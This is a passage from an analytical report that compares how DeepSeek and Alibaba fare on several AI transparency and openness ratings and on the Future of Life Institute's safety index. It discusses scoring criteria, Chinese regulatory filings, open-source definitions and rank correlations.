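| Model | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
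| Downstream | 5 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

The agent found more than people did on 14 of Alibaba's 36 downstream indicators, the most for any of the six companies. Wan and colleagues think the domains differ because upstream details tend to be in a few long papers that someone has to read closely, while downstream details are scattered over many web pages.

Much of what the agent found for Alibaba probably didn't earn points. Stanford CRFM's report on the company doesn't label the agent's findings, but 16 downstream entries contain text in the agent's standard format, a finding followed by its web address in parentheses. Only four of them earned a point. The other 12 include the download figures and customer names that fell short of the criteria. This suggests missed web pages were not the main reason for Alibaba's low downstream score.

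It's harder to judge how well the Chinese-language search worked. Apart from model download pages, the report on Alibaba cites Chinese-language pages for only five indicators, and the report on DeepSeek for two. The searchers may have found little because the companies publish most of their technical documentation in English. But Chinese companies also announce a lot on WeChat, which ordinary search engines cover poorly, and Wan and colleagues don't mention WeChat among their sources.

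### Did Alibaba reply to its draft scores?

DeepSeek gave feedback on its draft report. Wan and colleagues don't list Alibaba among the companies that did, but their list may be incomplete, since their acknowledgments also thank staff at Mistral and xAI for engaging with the project. The acknowledgments name nobody at Alibaba, though they thank four people for helping the team engage Chinese companies.

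The entry on government commitments in DeepSeek's report looks like the company's reply, because it uses the first person ("We also participated"). Alibaba received the same point, with a link to the same Chinese web page. Wan and colleagues changed a few scores at this stage to keep their standards consistent across companies, so Alibaba may have benefited from DeepSeek's reply.

If Alibaba had gained the average 9.7 points during the response period, its score would have risen from 26 to about 36, just above OpenAI's. Alibaba might well have gained less, because that average includes the seven companies that had chosen to take part.

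### Do the indicators assume Western institutions?

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some indicators may reflect a US-centric or Western view, especially since the whole team is based in the United States. For example, they note that Chinese companies may have other ways of working with the authorities than the government oversight indicators assume. They also aligned their indicators with the EU's template for training data summaries, but mention no similar effort for Chinese rules.

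The sample answers cite Western examples, including METR (an American organization that evaluates AI models), the bug bounty company HackerOne, the UK's AI Security Institute and commitments to the White House. A company can also earn the points with Chinese equivalents, as DeepSeek and Alibaba both did for government commitments.

Eight of the indicators that DeepSeek and Alibaba both missed seem most open to this objection. They cover outside evaluation before release, contracted risk evaluators, bug bounties, responsible disclosure, safe harbors for researchers, evaluation with government bodies, oversight bodies and whistleblower protection. With all eight points, DeepSeek would have scored 40 and moved from eighth to sixth, and Alibaba would have scored 34 and moved from tenth to ninth.

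Even this is generous, because a company can earn the point on any of the eight indicators by stating that it has no such arrangement. Some of the practices are also familiar in China. Alibaba, for example, has long paid outsiders who report security flaws through its Alibaba Security Response Center. To earn the bug bounty point, it would have to make clear that the program covers Qwen 3.

Several American companies did just as badly. Midjourney and xAI earned none of the seven points for post-deployment monitoring, a category that includes four of these eight indicators, while Israel's AI21 Labs earned five. Only six of the eight are in the downstream domain, so they explain at most six of the 29 points DeepSeek missed there and the 28 Alibaba missed. Most of the other downstream indicators cover things like monthly users and summaries of user feedback, which don't depend on Western institutions.

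### What Chinese companies file with regulators

A stronger version of the objection is that Chinese developers disclose a lot to the government that the index doesn't count. China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied to services offered to the public in China since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, it must also register the generative AI service itself before launch.

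| Requirement | What regulators receive | What the public can see | Closest FMTI indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | The algorithm's type and use, and a self-assessment | A short description of how the algorithm works and its purpose | Basic properties, but only if the description includes details such as the model's size |
| Service registration and security assessment | Test results, data-labeling rules, blocked keywords and test questions | The names of the service and company, and a registration number | None |
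| Information for users | No routine filing | Intended users and uses, and how the company handles complaints | Permitted users, permitted uses and, in part, misuse reporting |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No routine filing | The labeling method, in the user agreement | Detection of AI-generated content |

Some of the unpublished material would be very relevant to the FMTI. A Chinese technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks for companies to assess, from discrimination to content that violates "core socialist values". Companies must test the service with at least 1,000 prompts, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A developer that published its list of risks and detailed results at launch could plausibly earn two FMTI points, one for listing its risks and one for testing them. Alibaba earned neither, and DeepSeek earned only the first.

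Regulators can also ask a company to explain the sources, size and types of its training data and its rules for labeling. Several of the upstream indicators that both companies missed cover similar information. But the Interim Measures don't require companies to publish the answers, and they require officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

The information that companies must publish would add few points. Both companies already have the points for permitted users and uses. The complaint rules require a company to publish its procedure and how quickly it will respond, which covers two of the three parts of the misuse reporting indicator. The rules don't cover the third part, which is whether and when the company publishes the outcome.

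Labeling is more promising. Since September 1, 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to put hidden labels in the metadata of AI-generated files and to explain their labeling method in the user agreement. Under the FMTI, metadata and watermarks count as ways of detecting AI-generated content, so a company that clearly explains its labeling could earn the point. Both companies scored zero, but the rules took effect only after the first round of scoring. A strict scorer might still object that R1 and Qwen 3 produce text, which users can copy without the label.

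Chinese rules may already have raised DeepSeek's score. Most of the evidence for three of its points (data processing methods, their purpose, and the list of risks) came from a policy page whose web address contains "model-algorithm-disclosure". China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms. The page gives similar information, though that doesn't prove DeepSeek wrote it to comply. Without those three points, DeepSeek would have scored 29.

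A transparency index can reasonably give no credit for private filings, because researchers, users and data workers can't read them. The FMTI's search covered public filings with regulators, and American companies get no credit for private ones either. But a company that scores zero for risk tests may still have shown results to a regulator. DeepSeek and Alibaba could probably gain some points by publishing parts of what they have already prepared for the authorities.

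## Do other openness ratings agree?

Three other ratings cover Chinese models, and all of them score individual models rather than companies. The European Open Source AI Index is a non-profit project run by a small team of academics and volunteers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and compares AI models, launched its Openness Index on December 1, 2025, eight days before the FMTI's third edition. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies 24 FMTI indicators on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to 41 releases from different developers.

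The ratings differ a lot in what they give credit for.

| Rating | Scale | Weights and license | Training data | Use, effects and company policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI | 100 indicators | 1 | 20 | 36 |
| European index | 12 criteria | 3 | 3 | None |
| Artificial Analysis | 18 points, converted to a score out of 100 | 6 | 6 | None |
| Islam and Zaman | 24 indicators | None | 15 | None |

A model with open weights and a permissive license can therefore get a third of Artificial Analysis's points even if its developer explains nothing about how it made the model. Neither Artificial Analysis nor the European index has a criterion for most of the subjects on which DeepSeek and Alibaba did worst in the FMTI, such as usage data, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

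### The European index

The Radboud team marks each model as open, partial or closed on every criterion. The criteria cover data, weights, license, training code and its documentation, hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper and a model card. In the project's earlier tables, an open mark counted as one point and a partial mark as half.

The European Open Source AI Index listed 123 systems in August 2026. The list doesn't show total scores, but it seems to run from most to least open, because it starts with a model the index's team has called highly open and ends with one the team has called the least open "open" assistant.

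| Developer | Model | Place out of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence | YuLan-Mini | 1 |
| 01.AI | Yi-34B | 53 |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-7B | 57 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 66 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 74 |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B | 78 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 82 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | 88 |
| MiniMax | M2.5 | 114 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | 118 |

Small differences in rank mean little. Much of the list is made up of runs of names in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that the models within each run are tied. One run of nine names includes both Seed-OSS and Kimi K2.5. Baidu has no model on the list.

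The top-ranked model, YuLan-Mini, comes from a school at Renmin University in Beijing, so being in China doesn't prevent a developer from publishing its data and code. The Chinese companies' commercial models rank much lower, as do most American companies' open models.

Models from the same company can also rank far apart. Alibaba's Marco ranks 68th, 50 places above Qwen, and MiniMax's SynLogic ranks 46th, well above M2.5. A company's average would depend heavily on which of its models the team included.

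The team's notes on individual models help explain the order. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek V3* entry, from August 2025, credits DeepSeek with a fairly detailed technical report and the release of both the base model (the version before post-training) and the finished one. But it also notes that the only information it found about the training data was its size and languages, that the code was sparse, and that the model card didn't cover risks, biases or intended uses. R1 probably ranks above V3.2 because it has a paper in *Nature*, and peer review is one of the criteria.

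Base weights let researchers study what a model learned before its developer trained it to behave like an assistant. Alibaba published them for Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its QwQ-32B reasoning model, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *QwQ-32B* entry. The index's *Qwen-Coder* entry lists none for Qwen3-Coder, a later coding model. Moonshot also published base weights for Kimi K2 but not for K2.5. The index's main list gives Qwen's base model as "unspecified", which may partly explain Qwen's low ranking.

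MiniMax-M2.5 had weights for both stages but little else. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* entry lists no data sources, training code or preprint. It lists the license as a modified MIT license without approval from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that reviews open-source licenses. The index's *GLM* entry lists some code for Zhipu's GLM-4.5, but no data sources or hardware information.

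### What fully open models add

Artificial Analysis divides its 18 points equally among six components. Its scoring guide uses DeepSeek-V3.2 as an example for several of them, and the model's MIT license gets full marks, so readers can work out most of its score. The table compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

| Component (3 points each) | OLMo 3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
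|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | 3 | 3 |
| License for the weights | 3 | 3 |
| Access to the training data | 3 | 0 |
| License for the training data | 1 | 0 |
| Description of the method | 3 | 2 |
| Training code and tools | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Total | 16 | 8 or 9 |
| Score out of 100 | 89 | 44 or 50 |

DeepSeek would get the extra point for code and tools if it had named the software frameworks it used and they were freely available. Either way, it earned all six availability points and at most three of the 12 transparency points. OLMo 3 earned ten of those 12, losing two because its data license requires users to credit the source.

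No model has a perfect score in Artificial Analysis's current table. Fourteen are tied for first at 89, followed by one from Nvidia at 83, and none of the fifteen comes from a Chinese developer. But the zeros for data are common among American companies too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which also has open weights, got zero for access to both its pretraining and post-training data.

*Apertus*, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, shows more concretely what DeepSeek and Alibaba leave out. With *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers released the weights and the code for training and evaluation. Every training dataset is public, and a spreadsheet identifies the version they used. They also published the EU's summary of training content. An outsider could use this material to check whether the data contained a particular book or test questions, which isn't possible with R1 or Qwen 3.

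In one respect, though, R1 and Qwen 3 are easier to obtain than Apertus. Users must agree to an acceptable use policy before downloading Apertus, whereas the licenses for the two Chinese models contain no such restrictions.

DeepSeek writes detailed papers about its methods but names few data sources, and it may have a commercial reason for this. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who work on the European index, suggest that DeepSeek's main strategic advantage is a carefully selected dataset, and that keeping it secret lets the company publish its techniques without much risk that a competitor will overtake it.

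Models released with their data are also generally less capable. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has an openness score of 83, scores 14 on Artificial Analysis's test of general capability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 33, according to Artificial Analysis's *开放权重模型比较*, a November 2026 comparison of open-weight models. Nvidia's model has about a fifth as many parameters, so its lower score doesn't show that publishing the data held it back.

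### Qwen 3 in three ratings

The ratings of Qwen 3, the model for which Alibaba scored 26 points in the FMTI, show how much the choice of criteria matters. Artificial Analysis rated the same model family. The closest detailed entry in the European index covers Qwen3-Coder and cites the same technical report.

| Subject | FMTI | Artificial Analysis | European index (Qwen3-Coder) |
|---|---|---|---|
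| Weights of the finished model | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | Released |
| Weights of the base model | No indicator | No separate points | Not released |
| Permissive license | No extra credit | 3 of 3 | Apache 2.0, which the OSI approves |
| Training data | 3 of 20 | 0 to 1 of 6 | Nothing documented |
| Training method and code | 2 of 3 | 1 or 2 of 6 | Technical report and sparse code |
| Use, effects and company policies | 8 of 36 | Not rated | Not rated |

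Qwen 3 gets at least seven of 18 points (39 out of 100) on Artificial Analysis's scale, and six of those seven are for its weights and their license. The open-weights indicator accounts for one of Alibaba's 26 points in the FMTI.

The European index requires different information about training data from what earned Alibaba its three FMTI points. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) explains that the index's team accepts a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset, but not a total token count. A company that published only its filtering method would satisfy the European index on this point but still miss nearly all of the FMTI's 20 data indicators.

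Closing the model would also affect the two scores very differently. Artificial Analysis gives the closed Qwen3-Max two of the six availability points instead of all six, a difference of 22 points on its 100-point scale. In the FMTI, a closed but equally well-documented Qwen 3 would lose about two points.

The choice of criteria can reverse the order of two companies. OpenAI's o3 finished nine points ahead of Qwen 3 in the FMTI. Artificial Analysis gives o3 a 6, at least 33 points behind Qwen 3, because its weights are closed, users can't see all of its output, and OpenAI published little about its data or methods. The Artificial Analysis rating would be more useful to someone who wants to run a model on their own servers, but it doesn't cover how either company handles misuse.

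### Are these models open source?

The OSI finalized its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer has to provide three things:

- the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

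Developers must describe all the data, including where it came from and how they selected, labeled and filtered it. They must also say where others can get the parts that are publicly available or for sale. They don't have to release the data itself, which disappointed some open-source advocates.

R1 and Qwen 3 meet the requirement for weights but not the other two, since neither company published its training code or a full account of its data. An MIT or Apache license doesn't change this, because it covers only what the company has released.

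Blankvoort and Dingemanse reached the same conclusion about DeepSeek in January 2025, calling its models "at best 'open weights', not open source". They also questioned a custom license that DeepSeek used for some of its weights. That objection no longer applies to newer models, since DeepSeek lists the MIT license for both the weights and the code of V3.2, but their objections about data and training code still apply.

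Failing the OSI's definition may not matter much commercially. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the definition did not gain support and that rating each component separately is probably better. Its examples are the Stanford and Radboud indices and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into three classes. Many people now call models like R1 "open-weight", which is more accurate than "open source" and avoids the argument over the definition.

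Islam and Zaman used a similar distinction to group the releases they scored. The 14 that came with substantial training code and data information scored between 14 and 18 out of 24, while the 27 open-weight ones scored between 1 and 10. Some of that gap comes from the grouping itself, because releasing code and data both puts a model in the first group and earns it points. But no open-weight model came close to making up the difference through written documentation.

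### Different criteria or different models?

Five companies had open flagships in the FMTI, and all five also have models in the European index.

| Company | FMTI model and score | European index model and place |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3: 95 | Granite 4.0: 71 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6: 66 | Jamba2: 87 |
| DeepSeek | R1: 32 | R1: 66 |
| Meta | Llama 4: 31 | Llama 4: 86 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3: 26 | Qwen: 118 |

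In both indices, Alibaba is last and R1 is ahead of Llama 4. The main difference is IBM, which scored almost three times as many points as DeepSeek in the FMTI but is slightly below R1 in the European index. Newer versions of IBM's model may have less documentation. The Radboud team also may not have used the report IBM wrote for the FMTI as evidence.

Islam and Zaman used the same indicators for every release, so their audit shows the effect of the version more clearly. DeepSeek scored 6 out of 24 for each of its first three entries, then 5, 4 and 3. Qwen scored 5, then 3 twice, then 5 again. Qwen is ahead of DeepSeek in the most recent entries, although DeepSeek had nearly twice as many upstream points in the FMTI.

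Part of the reversal comes from what the audit leaves out, such as the data and computing power DeepSeek used to turn V3-Base into R1. Another part may come from Islam and Zaman's rule that information from an earlier model counted only if the developer had explicitly stated that it still applied. The FMTI's scorers, by contrast, used the V3 technical report as evidence for R1. Someone reading about DeepSeek's latest model would learn less than someone reading about an earlier one, but the decline doesn't mean DeepSeek withdrew anything.

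The scoring is reasonably careful. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers then checked all of them against the sources. But the second researcher could see the earlier answers, so they could not measure how often two people scoring independently would agree. A one-point difference could easily come from interpretation, though three successive declines are harder to explain that way.

A single update can change a model's openness rating. Artificial Analysis gave Zhipu's GLM-4.5 all three points for describing its method, but GLM-4.6 only one. Like Islam and Zaman's rule for updates, the one in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* counts earlier information only if the developer declares that it still applies. The two lost points lower GLM-4.6's score by 11 out of 100, even though both models have open weights.

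The European list is also somewhat out of date. In August 2026 it still listed DeepSeek-V3.2 as DeepSeek's newest model, four months after V4's release, and by November Moonshot and Zhipu had moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. Its rankings are therefore weak evidence about these companies' current documentation.

For Alibaba, the bigger problem may be which models the European index includes. According to its rules on Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, it covers models that their makers describe or market as open. Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* confirms that the company keeps its most capable models closed, so the index would keep rating an open Qwen model even if the FMTI switched to a closed one.

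## Do transparency scores match safety grades?

A company can be open about how it built a model and still do little about the model's risks. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) rates companies on how they handle those risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale dangers from technology, publishes the index about twice a year.

The winter 2025 edition came out in December 2025, the same month as the third FMTI, and seven companies appear in both. The two rankings are fairly similar. Anthropic is first in both, and Google and OpenAI take the next two places. But DeepSeek does better in the FMTI, and xAI does much better in the safety index.

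### How the safety index works

The winter 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, bug bounties |
| Current harms | 7 | Safety benchmark results, protection against tampering, watermarks, privacy |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published policies on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit |
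| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and research on this |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblower protection |
| Information sharing | 10 | System prompts, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

An indicator here, unlike in the FMTI, is a heading under which the institute's staff collect evidence about each company. A panel of eight experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

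The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. Not every expert graded every domain, but each domain needed at least three grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The FMTI, by contrast, publishes a reason for every point.

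The evidence came from public documents and a 34-question survey, which companies had less than three weeks to complete. The experts graded each company against a written scale. In risk assessment, for example, a C means partial tests with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment at all. No company got an overall grade above C+.

For the winter 2025 edition, the institute also gave the experts a summary of the Chinese rules relevant to each domain. It acknowledged that a fair comparison is difficult because American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies may respond more to draft laws and government standards.

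### Three rounds of grades for Chinese companies

DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai) both received failing grades in the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which did not cover Alibaba. Both companies' grades rose in the winter edition, then fell in the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Edition | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
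| Summer 2025 | F (0.37) | Not graded | F (0.62) |
| Winter 2025 | D (1.02) | D- (0.98) | D (1.12) |
| Summer 2026 | F (0.47) | D- (0.87) | D- (0.88) |

Some of the rise in winter 2025 probably came from changes to the index. That edition introduced the summaries of Chinese rules, replaced some of the benchmarks and added two experts to the panel. The only progress the institute listed for DeepSeek was that its employees had become more outspoken about severe risks and it had helped write standards, which hardly seems enough to raise its score from 0.37 to 1.02.

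The domain grades also suggest that the experts became stricter in 2026.

| Domain | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D → F | D → F | D+ → F |
| Current harms | D+ → D- | D+ → C- | D → C- |
| Safety frameworks | F → F | F → D- | D- → D- |
| Existential safety | F → F | F → F | F → F |
| Governance and accountability | D → F | D+ → D- | D → F |
| Information sharing | C- → D- | D+ → D | C- → D |

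In winter 2025, the institute found no evidence for DeepSeek or Alibaba on any of the six risk assessment indicators. Under the written scale, that should have meant an F, but the institute gave both companies a D. Their F in 2026 may reflect a more literal reading of the scale rather than worse practices.

None of the three companies had published a safety framework by June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute writes on the web page for that edition that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It also calls their reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. But all three work under the same national rules, so the rules can't explain why DeepSeek scored about half as much as the other two.

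The institute noted some progress by Alibaba, including better-than-expected benchmark results, and described Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers. It listed no progress for DeepSeek. The grades don't cover the safety documents and tests that Chinese companies announced in the autumn of 2026.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, supplied the indicators for the safety frameworks domain. Its own ratings assess published frameworks, so they are little help in comparing three companies that haven't published one.

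### How closely do the rankings match?

The table uses the winter 2025 grades because they are closest in time to the FMTI scores. The safety index grades Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, while the FMTI scores Google.

| Company | FMTI score | FMTI rank | Safety score | Safety rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.08 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
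| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.31 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **DeepSeek** | 32 | 4 | 1.02 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Alibaba** | 26 | 6 | 0.98 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 7 | 1.17 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | | | | | 16 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula multiplies the total of the squared differences by 6, divides by n(n² − 1), where n is the number of companies, and subtracts the result from 1:

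1 − (6 × 16) / (7 × 48) = 1 − 96/336 ≈ 0.71

This is a fairly strong correlation, but seven companies are too few to prove much. If the safety ranks were random, a correlation at least this high would come up about 4% of the time. xAI also has a large effect on the result. Its rank differs by three places between the two rankings, more than any other company's, and without it the correlation rises to 0.89.

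The two rankings are similar mainly because both place Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the top three and DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and xAI in the bottom four. Within the bottom four, the rankings are negatively correlated (−0.4).

The safety ranks of those four companies mean little because their scores are within 0.19 of each other. In a domain graded by only three experts, one expert raising Alibaba's grade by a full letter would have increased its overall score by 0.06, enough to pass DeepSeek. If we treat all four companies as tied, the correlation is 0.87.

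The summer 2026 grades give a similar correlation of 0.75, but the company whose safety and transparency ranks differ most has changed. xAI dropped to sixth of the seven, close to its FMTI rank, while DeepSeek dropped to last, three places below its FMTI rank.

The two indices don't always assess the same model, either. Both assessed DeepSeek's R1, but the safety index mostly graded Alibaba on Qwen3-Max, which is closed, while the FMTI scored the open Qwen 3. The three most transparent companies in the FMTI, IBM (95 points), Writer and AI21 Labs, have no safety grades to compare with their transparency scores, because the institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are.

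### What the two indices have in common

Both indices cover risk thresholds, outside evaluation, whistleblower policies and incident reporting. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on all four in the FMTI. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found on the first three in winter 2025.

| Company | Risk thresholds | Outside testing before release | Quality of whistleblower policy, out of 10 |
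|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Named testers | 4.7 |
| Google | Published | Unnamed testers | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | Published | Named testers | 4.8 |
| xAI | Published | Unnamed testers | 1.0 |
| Meta | Published | None found | 2.2 |
| Zhipu | None found | A Chinese state research institute (CAICT) | 0.0 |
| **DeepSeek** | None found | None found | 0.0 |
| **Alibaba** | None found | None found | 0.5 |

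Alibaba's half point came from its code of ethics, which mentions a procedure for reporting violations and protection from retaliation. Zhipu had unusually good terms for outside testing. It told the institute that evaluators could use a version of its model without safety training and publish their results without Zhipu's approval once the model was released. It also wrote that it had published a safety framework, but the institute couldn't find one.

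The experts gave Chinese companies some credit on incident reporting because China's chatbot rules require them to report illegal AI-generated content and misuse to the authorities. The FMTI gives points only for a reporting procedure that the public can read.

The indices reached different results on several other subjects that both cover.

| Subject | FMTI | Safety index |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A point for DeepSeek, none for Alibaba | No transparency from either company |
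| How the model should behave | A point for each | No detailed specification from either company |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No points | Credit for both, because a Chinese standard requires labels |
| Government commitments | A point for each, for joining a Chinese pledge | Neither signed the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul |

The safety index had stricter criteria for documents. DeepSeek earned an FMTI point for its one-sentence default prompt, but the institute looks for the prompts that companies use in their own products. It also excludes brief descriptions of how a model should behave, which were all that the two companies had published. The safety index was more lenient about labels because it counted what the law required, while the FMTI's scorers looked for an explanation from the company.

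### What only one index counts

The safety index barely covers the disclosures about training data, compute and architecture that earn points in the FMTI, or how many people use the model. DeepSeek could therefore publish its full list of data sources without clearly improving its safety grade.

The safety index includes much that the FMTI leaves out. Its safety frameworks domain covers how a company identifies dangers, sets limits and assigns responsibility. The experts also consider whether the company's legal structure allows it to put safety before profit, and whether the company lobbies against safety laws.

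DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored 0.00 in existential safety, meaning every expert who graded the domain failed them. The institute found no strategy from either company for controlling highly advanced AI. It counted two relevant research publications from Alibaba and none from DeepSeek or Zhipu, compared with 34 from Anthropic, which still received only a D in the domain.

The harm benchmarks are the most direct evidence in the safety index because they test how the models behave.

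| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu | Range of the other five companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.84–0.98 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.40–0.93 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Center for AI Safety benchmarks (lower is better) | 62.9 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 38.8–67.8 |

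HELM Safety covers harms such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench gives a model 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies and measures how often it refuses. TrustLLM covers areas including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety's set includes tests of honesty under pressure and resistance to misuse.

The results conflict. Alibaba came third of the eight companies on AIR-Bench, ahead of Google and Meta, but last on the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks. This may be partly because AIR-Bench tested an open Qwen3 model and the Center's benchmarks tested Qwen3-Max. The companies' TrustLLM scores are nearly the same. One of the experts advised treating such benchmarks with caution, because they are narrow and companies can sometimes game them.

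### Does technical openness explain the gap?

The ranks may differ because describing how a model was built earns points only in the FMTI. DeepSeek fits this explanation well. Its 18-point FMTI lead over xAI comes entirely from what it published about building and releasing R1, since no company scored lower than DeepSeek in the downstream domain.

The comparison with Alibaba gives a similar result. DeepSeek scored six points higher in the FMTI, but only one point higher (11 to 10) on the 50 indicators that cover evaluation, risk and use after release. In the safety index, it scored just 0.04 higher.

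Technical openness doesn't explain xAI's fourth place in the safety index, however. To see where that came from, we need the domain scores.

| Domain | xAI | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Current harms | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.50 | 1.62 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Existential safety | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
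| Governance and accountability | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.74 | 1.54 |
| Overall | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

Without the safety frameworks domain, xAI and DeepSeek would tie at 1.11, and Meta would fall from second place to last among these four companies, behind Alibaba. xAI had published a framework in August 2025, and DeepSeek had none. The experts criticized xAI's framework for covering few risks and for setting limits that didn't clearly affect the company's decisions, but it still earned a D+.

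### Do safety graders judge quality?

Another explanation is that the safety experts judge how good a company's practices are, while the FMTI records only whether the company has disclosed them. For example, a company that disclosed that it had no risk thresholds would earn the FMTI's point for thresholds but would still get a low grade from the experts for its safety framework.

On bug bounties, for example, OpenAI earned the FMTI's point and Anthropic did not, according to Wan and colleagues. OpenAI publishes rewards of up to $100,000, but its program covers ordinary security flaws and excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's program pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that reliably extracts detailed information about biological threats. The safety experts praised Anthropic's program for its relatively extensive coverage.

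The experts also consider practices that a company discloses. Alibaba's privacy policy offers users no way to keep their anonymized chats out of training, and the institute recorded this under user privacy. In the FMTI, clearly disclosing the same practice could have earned a point.

But quality explains less about the Chinese companies' grades than it might seem. DeepSeek and Alibaba failed on safety frameworks because the experts had no frameworks from them to read. The institute also gave whistleblower scores of zero wherever it had no information. It acknowledges that its reliance on public evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

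Current harms is the domain with the most direct evidence of quality, because four of its seven indicators are benchmark results. If xAI ranked higher in the safety index than in the FMTI, and DeepSeek lower, because the experts considered quality, we would expect the same shifts in this domain. But DeepSeek came fourth of the seven companies and xAI last, as in the FMTI. The two rankings differ only in that Alibaba and Meta swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.96. That figure may well be a coincidence, because I picked it from six domains and the FMTI doesn't test how models behave. Even so, the result suggests that xAI's higher overall rank in the safety index came from its documents and public statements rather than a safer model.

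### Who answered the survey?

Survey participation may explain the differences at least as well. In winter 2025, the five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not answer, took the bottom three. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this split would be 1 in 56.

The companies that did not respond also ranked lowest in summer 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named them as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which took the bottom four of the nine places. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after it started responding, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh after it stopped.

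Answering the survey can raise a company's grade, because it is one of the ten information sharing indicators and gives the experts evidence they can't find elsewhere. In winter 2025, for example, xAI used the survey to describe its outside testing and whistleblower protections. But companies that answer may also take safety more seriously, and the survey can't explain every change, since DeepSeek's score fell by more than half even though it didn't answer either time.

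Participation also affects FMTI scores, but the companies that took part in the FMTI were not the same ones that completed the safety survey. Meta wrote its own FMTI report but skipped the winter 2025 safety survey, while xAI completed the survey but did not write an FMTI report. Zhipu never replied to the FMTI team but completed the safety survey, and it has had the highest safety score of the Chinese companies in all three editions of the safety index. DeepSeek and Alibaba took part in neither, so their scores on both indices are probably somewhat too low.

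### Do open weights make a model safer?

DeepSeek's openness about R1 includes releasing its weights, and experts disagree about whether that improves safety.

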